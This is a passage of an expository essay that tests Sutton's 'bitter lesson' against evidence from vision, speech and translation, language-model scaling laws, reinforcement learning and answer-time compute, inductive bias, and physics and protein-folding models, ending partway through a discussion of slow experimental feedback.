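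The researchers trained both kinds of network on three datasets and compared them on ImageNet. With 1.3 million training images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million, the two were about level. With 303 million, the largest Vision Transformer classified 88.6 percent of images correctly, against 87.5 percent for a convolutional network, and needed about a quarter of the computation to train. The experiment fits Sutton's pattern, since built-in structure helped only when training data were scarce.

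Within months, however, Facebook researchers got a Vision Transformer to 83.1 percent using only the smallest of the three datasets. Much of the gain came from training on altered copies of the images, such as crops and mirror images. This reintroduces human knowledge in a different way, because a person has to know that mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows.

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. The best reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, matching Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. The assumption built into convolution had therefore not become a handicap even at that scale, contrary to Sutton's third observation, that the gains from built-in knowledge level off in the long run.

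Most leading vision models nevertheless use transformers. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, is a Vision Transformer with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta also used it to train smaller convolutional networks for devices with little computing power. Transformers are attractive partly because the same design handles text and images, so a developer can combine the two in one model.

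Building less structure into a model helps only above a certain scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network from 1989 and more than halved its error rate with modern techniques, using no additional data or compute. When he tried a miniature Vision Transformer with the same compute as the old network, it performed poorly, so researchers in 1989 would have been right to prefer convolution.

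### Language: from grammar rules to language models

Speech recognition also needs some knowledge of which sentences people are likely to say. "Two pears" and "too pairs" sound identical, so only the probability of the words can separate them. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, explains how IBM's group combined the two kinds of evidence. It chose the words W that gave the largest value of

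P(A | W) × P(W)

where P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce the recorded sounds A, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say them at all. Hidden Markov models supplied the first factor.

At first, the second came from an artificial grammar that the researchers had written, and the system relied heavily on it. In 1978, Bahl and colleagues at IBM reported that one version of their system made no errors on sentences from a 250-word artificial language. Without the grammar, it got 8.8 percent of the words wrong, and 53 percent of the sentences contained at least one error.

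Real English needs a far larger grammar. Coppola (2026) explains in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* that linguists had to write every rule, curate every dictionary entry, and check the results with experts who understood both the language and the logical notation. Coverage grew only as fast as people could do this work. When IBM's group moved to natural speech, Stan Petrick, the linguist who later reported on the 1977 panel, offered to "just make a little grammar", but according to Jelinek he never produced one.

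The group counted words instead. Its model predicts each word from the two before it, using a large collection of text. If "cup of" appears 200 times and "tea" follows 50 times, the estimate for "tea" is 0.25. But if "cup of cocoa" never appears, simple counting gives it a probability of zero, and the recognizer can never output it. IBM therefore mixed in the frequencies of shorter sequences. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word that never follows "cup of", makes up 0.1 percent of the words after "of" and 0.01 percent of all words gets

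0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00031.

This model uses almost nothing that linguists know about sentences, and Jelinek's group was sure that grammar would improve it. The group commissioned a large set of hand-analyzed sentences and tried adding parts of speech to the model, but this did not help. Some other refinements did, but Jelinek judged them not worth the complication once enormous amounts of text were available on the internet. This is good evidence for Sutton's claim that more data and computation can make clever additions pointless.

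In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E that maximized P(F | E) × P(E). It learned P(F | E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. An anonymous reviewer rejected the first paper, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". Google replaced its rule-based translation software with a statistical system in 2007 and began replacing that with neural networks in 2016. In Google's own comparison, the neural version reduced errors by an average of 60 percent.

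Today's language models predict the next word, as IBM's word counts did, but they can use thousands of earlier words to do it. The same model can translate, summarize and answer questions, whereas engineers used to build a separate pipeline for each task.

Coppola accepts this history but blames the failure of formal grammars on how much human labor they required, rather than on the grammars themselves. He argues that if language models can now write the rules and annotations, formal grammars could scale with computation too. In his tests, a grammar correctly analyzed all 33 sentences after their ambiguities had been removed, whereas a language model asked for the analysis directly got 12.4 percent of the links between words right. Thirty-three sentences are far too few to show that such a grammar could cover ordinary English, which earlier grammars failed to do.

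### Were the examples selected?

In all these cases, people had already produced many examples or could produce them cheaply, such as transcribed calls, labeled photographs and debates published in two languages. A computer could score each attempt, and rival teams could compare results on the same test. Many other problems have neither plentiful examples nor a way to score attempts automatically.

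Sutton also chose his examples after the results were known, and he presents them as some of the most prominent. If general methods had won in only four of twenty fields, an essay about those four would read just like his. To estimate how often general methods win, someone would have to list the fields where the two approaches competed, and only then check which won.

Varoquaux and colleagues collect cases in which deep learning did no better than other methods. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predicted better than neural networks and trained much faster. In a study of seizures in people with epilepsy, deep learning predicted outcomes no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. They also argue that popular benchmarks make scale look more useful than it is, because they don't represent the problems people need to solve.

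These cases count against the view that bigger models always perform better. They are weaker evidence against Sutton, since decision trees and logistic regression are general learning methods, not collections of expert rules. At least one of the cases may also be out of date. In January 2025, German researchers published TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, which outperformed the tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

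Results from after the essay provide a fairer test, because Sutton couldn't have selected them. The Vision Transformer and most progress in language models came after March 2019, and both broadly fit his prediction. But these fields have hundreds of millions of images or many billions of words to learn from, so their results are weak evidence about fields like epilepsy treatment, where there may never be that many patients.

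## How performance grows with compute, and what scaling laws do not show

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. Researchers at OpenAI published one for language models ten months after Sutton's essay, which gives no formula for how much a given amount of extra computation improves performance.

### The 2020 result

These scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test text, researchers calculate the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is the average of these numbers. It would be 0.69 if the model gave every token in the text a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability were 0.1.

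In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is the compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Making the network much wider and shallower, or much narrower and deeper, barely changed the loss as long as the number of weights stayed the same.

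The researchers saw no flattening in the loss at the largest scales they tried. They noted that the loss must flatten eventually, because the formula would otherwise take it toward zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with an explicit floor to more than 400 DeepMind training runs:

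L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

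The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so training with ten times the weights and ten times the tokens takes 100 times the compute. The loss is then 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The table continues the calculation, and its last column uses corrected constants that other researchers published in 2024.

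| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Weights | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 1.83 |

With the original constants, each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12, then to 0.06 and 0.03. Cutting that distance by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of compute, and each cut is smaller in absolute terms than the one before. Sutton's argument therefore needs compute to grow exponentially, because if it grew by a fixed amount each year, the yearly improvement would soon be almost zero.

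Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after reconstructing 240 of the data points from the colors in a published graph and finding that the formula didn't fit them. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them, which made their fitting program stop too early, and had also rounded the constants for publication. The new values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, Chinchilla is only 0.16 above the floor, so more than a third of the apparent room for improvement was an artifact of the original fit.

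In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and the data only 1.8 times bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights and should shrink toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, before the steps had shrunk, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

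Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing the number of weights and the amount of training data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the recommendation holds under various changes to the analysis.

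### How far the fits reach

A developer can fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to predict the performance of a larger one. These predictions are sometimes very accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models of particle physics data, then trained five larger ones with up to 100 times the compute of the biggest run in the fit. Every loss was within 0.7 percent of the prediction. For language models, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the documentation of an openly released model, cites laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit.

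Other studies found larger errors. Developers who run short of good text mix sources of different quality and repeat some of them. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that under these conditions the traditional scaling law predicted lower losses at high compute than the models achieved. The choice of formula also affects accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. When fitted to a restricted set of runs, it had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant predictions, but the two were about equally accurate when fitted to the full set.

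A small error in a fitted exponent also produces a larger error in predicted loss the further the curve is extrapolated, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the true exponent for compute is 0.045 and the fit gives 0.050, the predicted loss is off by about 2 percent at 100 times the compute and by 7 percent at a million times. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that researchers' choices about training and fitting can significantly change the results, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them.

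### Why loss is not ability

A forum analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the training compute of a recent leading model at around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 2,200 times Chinchilla's. For a Chinchilla-style model of that scale, the original formula gives a loss of about 1.77, which is 0.17 lower. Nobody could have worked out from that difference that the newer systems would write large programs or prove new theorems. (Better data and further training contributed as well, and the formula covers neither.)

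Ability can rise suddenly even while the loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. On a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When the Stanford team gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models' scores rose gradually with size.

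Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1 percent of such problems. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent.

The jumps still matter, even though Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes them less mysterious, because someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95 percent correct. Partial credit helps a forecaster only if someone has found the right way to award it before the jump.

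Some curves also bend for reasons other than all-or-nothing scoring. A small network learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, may memorize its training examples first and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a formula that smoothly joins several power laws, which fits such bends and can extrapolate past them. But runs from well before a bend may contain little sign of it.

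*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on one scale to get around the limits of single tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-curve as its ability increases, reaching 50 percent when ability equals the test's difficulty. Scores near zero give little information about when the steep part of the curve will begin, so performance is hardest to forecast on the most difficult tests. A single measure of ability also misses some of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. For example, Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images.

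*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, found that models trained on repeated or paraphrased text fell on a single curve relating loss to test scores, so loss alone was enough to predict their scores. But those models had at most 600 million weights and learned from closely related text. Adding mathematics to the training data can improve a model's mathematics without making it better at predicting celebrity news, and average loss on web text is then a poor guide to its mathematical ability.

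### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Chinchilla-type scaling laws describe pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining, usually on mathematics or programming problems, and reward the model when a checker accepts its answer.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They fitted an S-curve to the share of problems solved:

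share solved = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness. If a model starts at 25 percent, with a ceiling of 61 percent and a steepness of 2, it solves 43 percent of the problems at C = M. Four times that compute brings it to 59 percent, and quadrupling the compute again adds only 2 points. In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

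The performance ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, it rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers made a single calculation more precise. Before the change, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which corrupted the training signal. No amount of extra compute would have fixed this mismatch. Some methods that were ahead at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones, which Khatri and colleagues present as an instance of the bitter lesson.

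Company reports show straighter lines. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear growth, in which each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points, along with smooth gains on problems the model had not trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its training for log-linear gains over thousands of steps. These results are compatible with an S-curve, because its middle looks nearly straight when compute is plotted on a log scale. Scores can't pass 100 percent, so any such line must eventually flatten.

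Such forecasts have a short range so far. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found them reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. They also gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, identical training in mathematics. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Success in the trained subject therefore doesn't guarantee a more general gain. (Whether this training adds new ability or brings out what pretraining had already taught is a separate dispute.)

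### Longer reasoning at answer time

A trained model can also use more compute on each question. It may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and have a checker choose one. Meta similarly runs several copies of Muse Spark that reason in parallel, which improves the answer without making the user wait much longer.

The value of repeated attempts depends on how reliably a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. If the checker accepts every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones, then for every 1,000 attempts it accepts, on average, 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Only about 72 percent of accepted answers are therefore right, and making more attempts does not raise that share.

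Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, reported this kind of limit in coding shortly after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. With slightly imperfect checkers, performance often peaked at about 10 attempts and then declined. They expected longer reasoning to help mainly where answers are clearly right or wrong, and doubted that using millions of tokens on a real problem would be useful. That doubt has not held up, as Genewein and colleagues list long AI runs that produced mathematical proofs and moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results do fit the earlier expectation about where longer reasoning helps, since a proof checker or a set of software tests can evaluate this sort of work.

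In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare the two newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time. Developers typically needed 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more at answer time. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, each doubling of reinforcement learning compute added about half as many points as a doubling at answer time. Ord argues that developers could make such large increases only because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning. Companies pay for that reasoning every time someone asks a question, whereas they pay for training only once.

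Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this but argues that the conclusion is overstated. Ord has little data on reinforcement learning, which has probably become more efficient since the models in the comparison. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of achieving a given test score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. If prices fell tenfold each year, an answer that needs 100 times the usual reasoning would drop to today's usual price in two years. This answers Ord's worry for abilities that already exist, but anyone who wants the newest ability still has to pay the higher price at first.

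### What scaling requires

The smooth curves come from training runs that worked. Making a model bigger often fails, and the successful runs had to meet several conditions at once:

- The objective must keep rewarding improvement. Predicting the next token does, because there is nearly always some rarer pattern left to learn. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can reach a perfect score and stop learning.
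- The data must contain enough learnable structure, and it must resemble the work people want done. Random noise teaches nothing at any scale.
- The architecture must carry signals through many layers without letting them fade or explode. ResNet's shortcuts did this for very deep networks.
- The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, needs suitable settings. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when they planned the learning rate for a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one.
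- The infrastructure must keep thousands of chips working together with consistent arithmetic. Faults that do little harm in a small run can ruin a large one.

People met these conditions through years of engineering, and each increase in scale can break one of them again. Such engineering can help as much as new hardware. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods, and then needed less than a tenth of the compute to match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. Most of these improvements are general, like the better network designs in Go and vision, but they do not come automatically with more compute.

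### What a fitted curve says about human-level AI

The Chinchilla formula has no term for human-level ability, so using it to forecast that ability requires an assumption about how low the loss must be. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which *Now this is forecasting* discusses, bases this assumption on how much text a reader would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the reader would need as much text as a scientific paper contains, the model can presumably do the writing and reasoning that go into one.

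The loss minus the floor is the average evidence that an ideal reader gets from each token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the reader needs total evidence of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. With the original constants, that takes about 19 tokens for Chinchilla and 37 for a model with 100 times the compute. With the corrected constants, the figures are 29 and 67. Real readers would need much more text. Nobody knows exactly how much more, and the forecast depends heavily on that number and on the uncertain floor.

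Imitation is also an odd way to measure ability. A model could write text that passes for an average person's and still be unable to do research, because most text on the internet isn't research. Conversely, reinforcement learning can make a model better than nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems while its writing is still recognizably a machine's. Its pretraining loss would then understate its ability.

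## When built-in knowledge helps and when it holds a system back

Scaling laws describe how one kind of model improves as it grows, while Sutton compares two kinds. He predicts that methods with built-in knowledge lead at first and that general methods later overtake them. A standard result in statistics shows when this should happen.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning system prefer some patterns to others before it has seen any data. Every learner needs one, because examples alone never determine what lies between or beyond them. If a plant was 10 centimeters tall on Monday and 12 on Wednesday, assuming steady growth gives a height of 11 on Tuesday, but infinitely many other growth curves fit the same two measurements.

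Building a true assumption into a model can still make it worse. Hill (2024) points out in *The Bittersweet Lesson* that words that depend on each other are usually only one or two places apart. Recurrent networks suit this pattern well because they read a sentence word by word and tend to lose information about early words. Transformers, in which any word can influence any other directly, have no built-in bias toward short distances, yet they do better. Hill's explanation is that short links are so common that any good learner picks them up without help, while a built-in bias toward them makes the rare long links harder to learn.

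### Bias, variance and the crossing point

Apart from unavoidable noise, a model's prediction error has two parts. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited examples, because the model's assumptions are wrong. Variance is the error that comes from chance features of the particular examples the model was trained on. Strong built-in assumptions, known as a strong inductive bias, reduce variance because the model has less to learn from the data. They add bias only to the extent that they are false.

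In simple models, the variance part is roughly the variance of the noise times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers), divided by the number of examples. Suppose the noise variance is 1. A structured model has 5 parameters, but its assumption is slightly wrong, which costs it a fixed error of 0.05. A general model has 500 parameters and no such error. With n examples,

structured error = 0.05 + 5/n

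general error = 500/n

| Examples | Structured model | General model | Structured model, if its assumption were exactly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 9,900 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 0.05005 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050005 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |

The two errors are equal when 495/n = 0.05, which gives 9,900 examples. With fewer examples, the structured model is better, and with 1,000 its error is about a ninth of the general model's. Beyond 9,900 the general model is better, because the structured model's remaining error comes mostly from a false assumption, and more data hardly reduces it. This matches the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress plateaus and general methods eventually do better.

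The last column shows the limit of the lesson. If the assumption is exactly true, the general model's error stays 100 times as large. Arithmetic is an example, and as Nielsen notes, nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Still, at a million examples the general model's error is only 0.0005, and a developer may accept that to get a method that also works on other problems.

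The crossing point also depends on the size of the penalty for the false assumption. If the penalty were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the general model would need 99,000 examples to match the model with the built-in assumption. The crossing point in the table is also a number of examples, whereas Sutton writes about computation. A faster machine can play more games of Go, but it can't produce more patients with a rare disease, so in medicine cheaper computation may never give the general model enough examples to catch up.

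The variance formula overestimates the variance of large neural networks. Zhang's reading notes (2025) on Andrew Gordon Wilson's paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describe how networks often predict new data better as they gain weights, even after they have enough to fit the training data perfectly. Wilson attributes this to a "soft" inductive bias, meaning that the network can represent almost any pattern but favors simple ones. General models can therefore catch up with models that have built-in knowledge sooner than their number of weights suggests. Designers can also build in their own knowledge softly, as a preference that enough data will override, so that a wrong assumption need not limit performance permanently.

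### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

The no-free-lunch theorem, whose best-known form David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is a stricter statement about assumptions. Averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally, every method performs equally well. Suppose each of four boxes contains a 0 or a 1, and a learner has opened three. Two arrangements fit what it has seen, one with a 0 in the fourth box and one with a 1. Averaged over both, any rule for guessing is right half the time.

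So no method can learn without assumptions, however general it is. But the theorem does not require those assumptions to be about a particular domain or to come from an expert. It also gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and nearly all of these have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses. The problems people care about are full of regularities, and a method that expects regularities can do better on all of them. The theorem also does not limit AI to human-level performance, since it applies equally to human brains.

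*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, uses the theorem to argue that an AI able to do anything computable is infeasible. It also denies that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people, whose time and memory are limited, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but Sutton's forecast only requires a machine that outperforms people at the tasks they care about, not one that can solve every possible problem.

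### Experiments with exact symmetries

Physics offers a good test of the toy case because some of its assumptions are exactly true. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network is built so that rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way, while an ordinary network has to learn this from examples.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained an equivariant transformer and an ordinary one to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. Because a simulator produced the scenes, data was practically unlimited. The researchers varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and at every budget the equivariant model had about half the loss. The fitted curves, with C as the compute, were

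ordinary: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

By the first formula, halving the loss takes about 13 times the compute, so the built-in symmetry was worth roughly a 13-fold increase in compute. Extrapolated, the two curves meet at around 10²⁷ operations, close to the training compute of a leading language model. But that is 100 million times the compute of the largest run in the study, and the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the gap eventually closes.

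Counting operations also makes the equivariant model look more efficient than it is. The model performs many small calculations that current chips handle inefficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. That difference could erase most of the 13-fold advantage.

When Brehmer and colleagues restricted the training data, the equivariant model's lead over the ordinary transformer grew. The transformer caught up when they trained it on randomly transformed copies of the scenes, provided it went through the data thousands of times. Those copies contain human knowledge, as do the mirrored photographs used to train vision models.

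*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale in networks trained to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The loss was proportional to 1/C^0.14 for the network with no built-in symmetry and to 1/C^0.40 for the one with the most elaborate symmetry, where C is compute. Halving the loss therefore takes about 130 times the compute in the first case and less than 6 times in the second. This growing advantage is the opposite of what Sutton's third observation would lead us to expect. Training the network without symmetry on transformed copies of the data did not make its loss fall any faster as compute increased.

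This evidence has a gap, however. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because they found them unstable on the task, so their network without built-in symmetry was a different type that passes information between atoms. All their models also had to fit in the memory of a single chip.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did get an ordinary transformer to work. They took the architecture of the language model Llama 2, changed little except its input, and trained a version with a billion weights on the coordinates of atoms. They compared it with an equivariant network of the type that had scaled best for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. With the same 4 million training examples and the same number of operations, the transformer reached competitive accuracy and ran faster.

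The model had also learned much of the physics that designers usually build in. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it. In the early layers, one atom's influence on another fell off with roughly the square of the distance, as electric forces do, and dropped sharply at 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers usually set a cutoff by hand. But the model did not learn the conservation of energy well enough. In long simulations, the energy drifted in a version that predicted forces directly. Kreiman and colleagues fixed this with further training in which they calculated the forces from the predicted energy, which builds in a physical law.

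A comparison at one compute budget can't show which model improves faster as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compared models of many sizes on data about materials. Its equivariant network had a much lower loss than an ordinary transformer at every size and improved more with each added weight. Ordinary transformers can evidently learn a symmetry from data, but none of these experiments shows them overtaking a network with the symmetry built in, which is what the toy case predicts when the built-in assumption is exactly true.

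### Proteins

The history of protein folding looks more favorable to Sutton. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a 2021 review, explains that a computer treats a slightly rotated protein as a completely different object, so the designers made the part of the system that places the atoms equivariant.

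AlphaFold 3 dropped this feature. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that simplifying that part of AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only slightly. Keeping that part's geometry, which was designed for amino acids, would also have made it harder to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules. The new system starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step, a general technique that image generators also use. It predicts proteins more accurately than AlphaFold 2 did. The review *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2* notes that the redesigned part lacks almost everything that people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

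But DeepMind kept much specialized design in the rest of the system. A stack of 48 processing blocks tracks the relation between every pair of components, largely as before. AlphaFold 3 still compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, and it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Since DeepMind changed so many things at once, the gain in accuracy shows that a system can do without built-in symmetry, but not that removing it helped.

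Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went further and left out the pairwise processing, the comparison with related proteins and the built-in symmetry. Its largest model has 3 billion weights in standard transformer blocks, learns to handle rotations from randomly turned examples, and is competitive with the best specialized systems.

The training data supplied much of the missing knowledge. About 160,000 of the structures came from laboratory experiments, and nearly all of the other 9 million or so were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had done something similar on a smaller scale. AlphaFold 3 tended to invent neat structures for floppy parts of proteins, so its developers trained it on an older model's predictions, which leave those parts loose. Sutton expects built-in knowledge to inhibit progress in the long run, but here a system full of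 such knowledge produced the data that allowed a more general system to match it.

### Rodney Brooks's reply

This fits an objection that the roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a week after Sutton's essay appeared. In *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), he argues that general methods do not remove human ingenuity from AI but move it to another place:

- **Architecture.** People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude.
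- **Data.** One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, even though the color a camera records changes with the light. Collecting and labeling enough photographs to teach a network this is, for Brooks, as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it.
- **Hardware.** Engineers save power by designing chips around a particular network, which takes human analysis and may have to be repeated for the next problem.

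Brooks concludes that we should judge an AI system by all the resources it uses, including human work, computation and energy. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, summarizes his point as the claim that search and learning succeeded only because of people's design choices.

Later results have weakened the first of these claims. When trained on enough images, the Vision Transformer outperformed a convolutional network despite having much less built-in structure, and it took less computation to train.

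Brooks is right that people still design architectures, but they don't have to design a new one for every subject. Variants of the transformer now process text, photographs, molecules and proteins. Sutton recommends general designs of this kind. Hill similarly argues that designers should build in whatever helps a network to scale, learn or search, and leave out facts that it could easily find in the data.

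A reader who commented on Brooks's post thought both men were right, because learned image filters had beaten hand-designed ones but researchers still needed better ways to put knowledge into networks. The reader wrote that this knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it is not obvious how to do this. In the toy case, it means cutting the number of parameters without adding a fixed error.

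The point about data is harder to answer. Training on ordinary text has reduced the need for labels, but people wrote the text. Predicting how proteins fold depended on decades of laboratory work. In such fields, the next 9,900 examples may cost more than an expert's time. The structured model would be the sensible choice in that case, even though a better one exists in principle.

None of this refutes the forecast that superintelligence will arrive if research continues, because continued research includes continued human ingenuity.

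### When each test takes hours or weeks

Examples can also take a long time to obtain. In *The FIL Hypothesis* (June 2026), Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues observe that most of AI's famous successes came in areas where a computer can check an answer in less than a second. (FIL stands for feedback information loop, their term for the time between an answer and its verification.) A chemical synthesis can take weeks to test. A million rounds of feedback, one after another, take 12 days at a second each, 114 years at an hour each and more than 19,000 years at a week each. Rozanov and colleagues therefore expect expert knowledge to keep its value where feedback is slow.

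Their argument rests on two formulas. The number of tests a team can run is

M = k × B / τ

where k is the number of tests it can run at once, B is the time available and τ is the time each test takes. If each candidate solution has a probability p of working, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − (1 − p)^M

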